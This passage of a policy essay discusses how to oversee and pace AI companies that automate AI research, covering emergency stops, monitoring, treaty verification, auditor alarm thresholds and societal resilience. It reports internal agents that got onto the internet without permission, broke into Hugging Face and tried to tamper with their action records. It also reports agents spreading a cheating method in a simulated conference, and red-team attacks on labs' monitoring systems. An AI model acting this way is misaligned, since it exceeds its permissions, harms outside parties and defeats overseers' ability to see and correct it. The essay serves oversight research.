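Companies would also put pressure on the assessors, and a government could use the assessors' judgements to punish a company it disliked. GovAI warns of a similar abuse, in which a government slows research everywhere except at a favoured company. Compute limits are harder to manipulate this way because the same percentages apply to everyone. They seem the better first step while assessors have no agreed way to measure the risk.

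### Stopping an experiment in progress

An annual limit on research wouldn't stop a single experiment from going wrong within hours. GovAI proposes closer monitoring of high-stakes experiments, a way for companies and data centre operators to pause particular ones, and isolated networks for some research.

GovAI's main example of what could go wrong is an incident at OpenAI. The company had given about 1,200 internal agents cybersecurity tests to complete separately. The agents set up a message board to coordinate, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

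An emergency stop needs a record of which experiment is running on which chips, and monitoring that agents can't alter. Existing monitoring isn't good enough to rely on alone. METR staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system. In a separate three-week exercise, METR staff and a Redwood Research employee attacked OpenAI's. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities.

Someone also has to act on the warnings. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes a simulated mathematics conference where Google DeepMind put a hundred AI agents to work. A way of cheating spread through the group in 27 minutes while other agents complained to a channel that nobody was watching. According to Frontier's *AI Is Starting to Build Its Successor. Who Gets to Say Wait?* (2026), people read the complaints only afterward.

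Even someone who checked that channel every hour could have missed the whole episode. For events this fast, a program has to pause the experiment first and call a person afterwards. The program would sometimes be wrong, but continuing by mistake could do much more damage than pausing by mistake. Companies save copies of a model during training, so a mistaken pause might waste only a few hours of computing time.

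### Rivals, treaties and competition law

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that developers need enough time at each stage to make the next stage safe, even if AI does most of the safety work. The usual objection to slowing down is that others won't, and a company can't take that time if doing so just gives the lead to a less careful one.

A law can bind every company in one country, but not their competitors abroad. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States is about four to eight months ahead of China. It thinks China would take about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. These rough estimates suggest that the United States could slow down alone for about a year at most, and that a longer slowdown would need an international agreement. The United States might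 even gain from a short slowdown if companies used the time to protect their models from theft.

More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies have signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. The hard part is checking compliance. Inspectors would have to confirm that a data centre was serving customers and not secretly training a model. One method is to attach devices to its network to monitor traffic, which could help reveal training because the chips involved exchange data constantly. Inspectors would also need to know that no large data centre was missing from their list.

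This equipment isn't ready. The AI Futures Project says that without it, countries might have to shut down most of their AI chips for a while to reassure each other. The think tank IFP recommends that industry and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation lead a consortium to build verification tools and a fully verifiable data centre. It also wants intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor other countries' compute without their cooperation. Much of this work would be useful even if no treaty followed.

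Companies that agree to slow down risk antitrust claims. According to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Anthropic's chief executive had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks. A limit set by law would largely avoid the problem, because a company that obeys a law isn't making a deal with its competitors. Auditors could also collect each company's figures separately, so that competitors never had to exchange them.

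### Setting the alarm below the danger level

Until governments adopt limits like these, auditors will have to work while the company carries on. METR published its review of Anthropic's August risk report 12 weeks after the report appeared. If an auditor starts a three-month review only when a model reaches a dangerous level, the company will be well past that level by the end. The alarm has to go off earlier:

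alarm level = danger level / 2^(response time / doubling time)

If capability doubles every 3.6 months, as time horizons have recently done, the alarm must be 2^(3/3.6) ≈ 1.8 times below the danger level. If capability doubles every 1.8 months, it must be 3.2 times below. The table shows how many times lower the alarm must be for other response times:

| Time from alarm to action | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 1.8 months | Every 11 days |
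|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| One month | 1.2 | 1.5 | 6.9 |
| Three months | 1.8 | 3.2 | 320 |
| Six months | 3.2 | 10 | 100,000 |

Suppose the danger level is a time horizon of 330 hours, or two months of work. If responding takes three months, the alarm should go off at about 185 hours if time horizons double every 3.6 months, and at about 104 hours if they double every 1.8 months. If they double every 11 days, which is ten times the recent pace, it should go off at about one hour, a level GPT-5 passed long ago. No margin is large enough for a three-month audit at that speed, so auditors would have to finish within weeks or have the power to slow the company down.

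Even at today's pace, a margin of 1.8 is too small. If auditors test once a month, a model could cross the alarm threshold just after a test, and the extra month raises the required margin to 2.2. If the pace of progress rises steadily to double its starting rate during a three-month audit, the margin has to be 2.4. Measurement error can matter more than either of these. METR put Mythos Preview's time horizon at at least 16 hours, with an upper bound of 55 hours, or 3.4 times the lower figure. Allowing for an error of that size would raise the margin from 1.8 to about 6.

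Capability also arrives in jumps, because each round of improvement takes time. If one training run makes a model four times as capable, the new model can exceed the danger level even though the previous one was below the alarm level. Auditors would then need to set the alarm below a quarter of the danger level, or get permission to test models partway through training.

A wide margin between the alarm and the danger level means more false alarms, because progress might stall or the danger level might turn out to be higher than anyone thought. A company that had stopped work several times for nothing would start ignoring the alarm. It would help if the alarm only started an audit, and the company halted work only when the AI reached the danger level or the audit ran late. A false alarm would then mostly take up the auditors' time.

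### When the evidence is late or unclear

The margin depends on how fast capability is growing, so an auditor has to measure the rate of growth as well as the current level. Two companies could both have models at half the danger level, yet one could have 3.6 months left and the other 1.8. Estimating a rate takes several measurements, and even with a year of data, METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up had a wide range. An auditor who can't narrow the range should plan for the fast end of it. Frontier's post suggests another useful sign, which is whether each new model shortens the time needed to build and independently validate its successor.

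Measuring a rate is much easier with continuous access. An auditor who visits once a year has to guess what happened between visits. But auditors who work alongside the staff for years may adopt their assumptions, and the company will learn what they check. One solution is to have auditors based at the company collect the evidence and colleagues elsewhere, who rotate between companies, draw the conclusions. This needs more staff than METR had for its study of Anthropic.

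Time may run out before the auditor reaches a conclusion. Unless the company and the auditor have agreed what happens then, the company will probably continue, because stopping is expensive and nobody has shown that it must. The company would then benefit from slow or ambiguous evidence. A better default is that it can't use the new model for AI research until the audit ends. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed a warning threshold, but it said so only in November. Under this default, Anthropic couldn't have used those models for AI research in the meantime.

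That gives an auditor a lot of power. A slow or hostile auditor could hold up a company by failing to finish, and even a good one would face pressure to approve a model early. The default could therefore cover only the riskiest uses, and a second assessor could take over after a fixed extension. The company and the auditor should write down these terms before the model exists, when neither knows which side the terms will favour.

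Finally, an auditor should state what it didn't see and what it saw but couldn't understand. More access would help with evidence the company withheld, while ambiguous evidence requires new experiments or results from later models. METR's assessment of Anthropic disclosed both kinds of gap. A company may use such admissions to dismiss an unwelcome finding, and a detailed list of blind spots could help a model or an employee avoid detection. The auditor can give those details to a regulator and tell the public how much the gaps weaken the conclusion.

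### Resilience instead of restraint

The proposals so far depend on watching or slowing a few companies, whereas Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan give priority to preparing everyone else. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they argue that how fast AI affects society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast AI improves. They call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

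CSET describes resilience as a low-regret policy because it would be useful whether or not progress accelerates. Its examples include defences against cyberattacks, emergency plans for rapid improvements in AI and preparation for upheaval in the job market. GovAI adds better medical countermeasures and access to AI tools that let citizens detect and contest unlawful uses of AI. Governments could do all of this without defining a limit on the pace of AI development or persuading China to accept one. These measures would also help protect against models from developers that no one audits.

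Slow adoption is less reassuring when the danger comes from an attacker or from the AI itself. A hospital may take years to change how it uses AI, but a criminal can use a new model to attack that hospital the day it is released. Better hospital defences wouldn't stop an AI company from losing control of a system in its own data centre, although they might limit the damage.

Some defences can't speed up as much as the threats they counter. GovAI points out that AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient. Defenders have an easier time with software, because AI can help them find and fix flaws quickly. A few weeks' warning from an embedded auditor could be enough for a software company with staff ready to install urgent fixes, but a vaccine manufacturer would need to have built its factory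 long before the warning.
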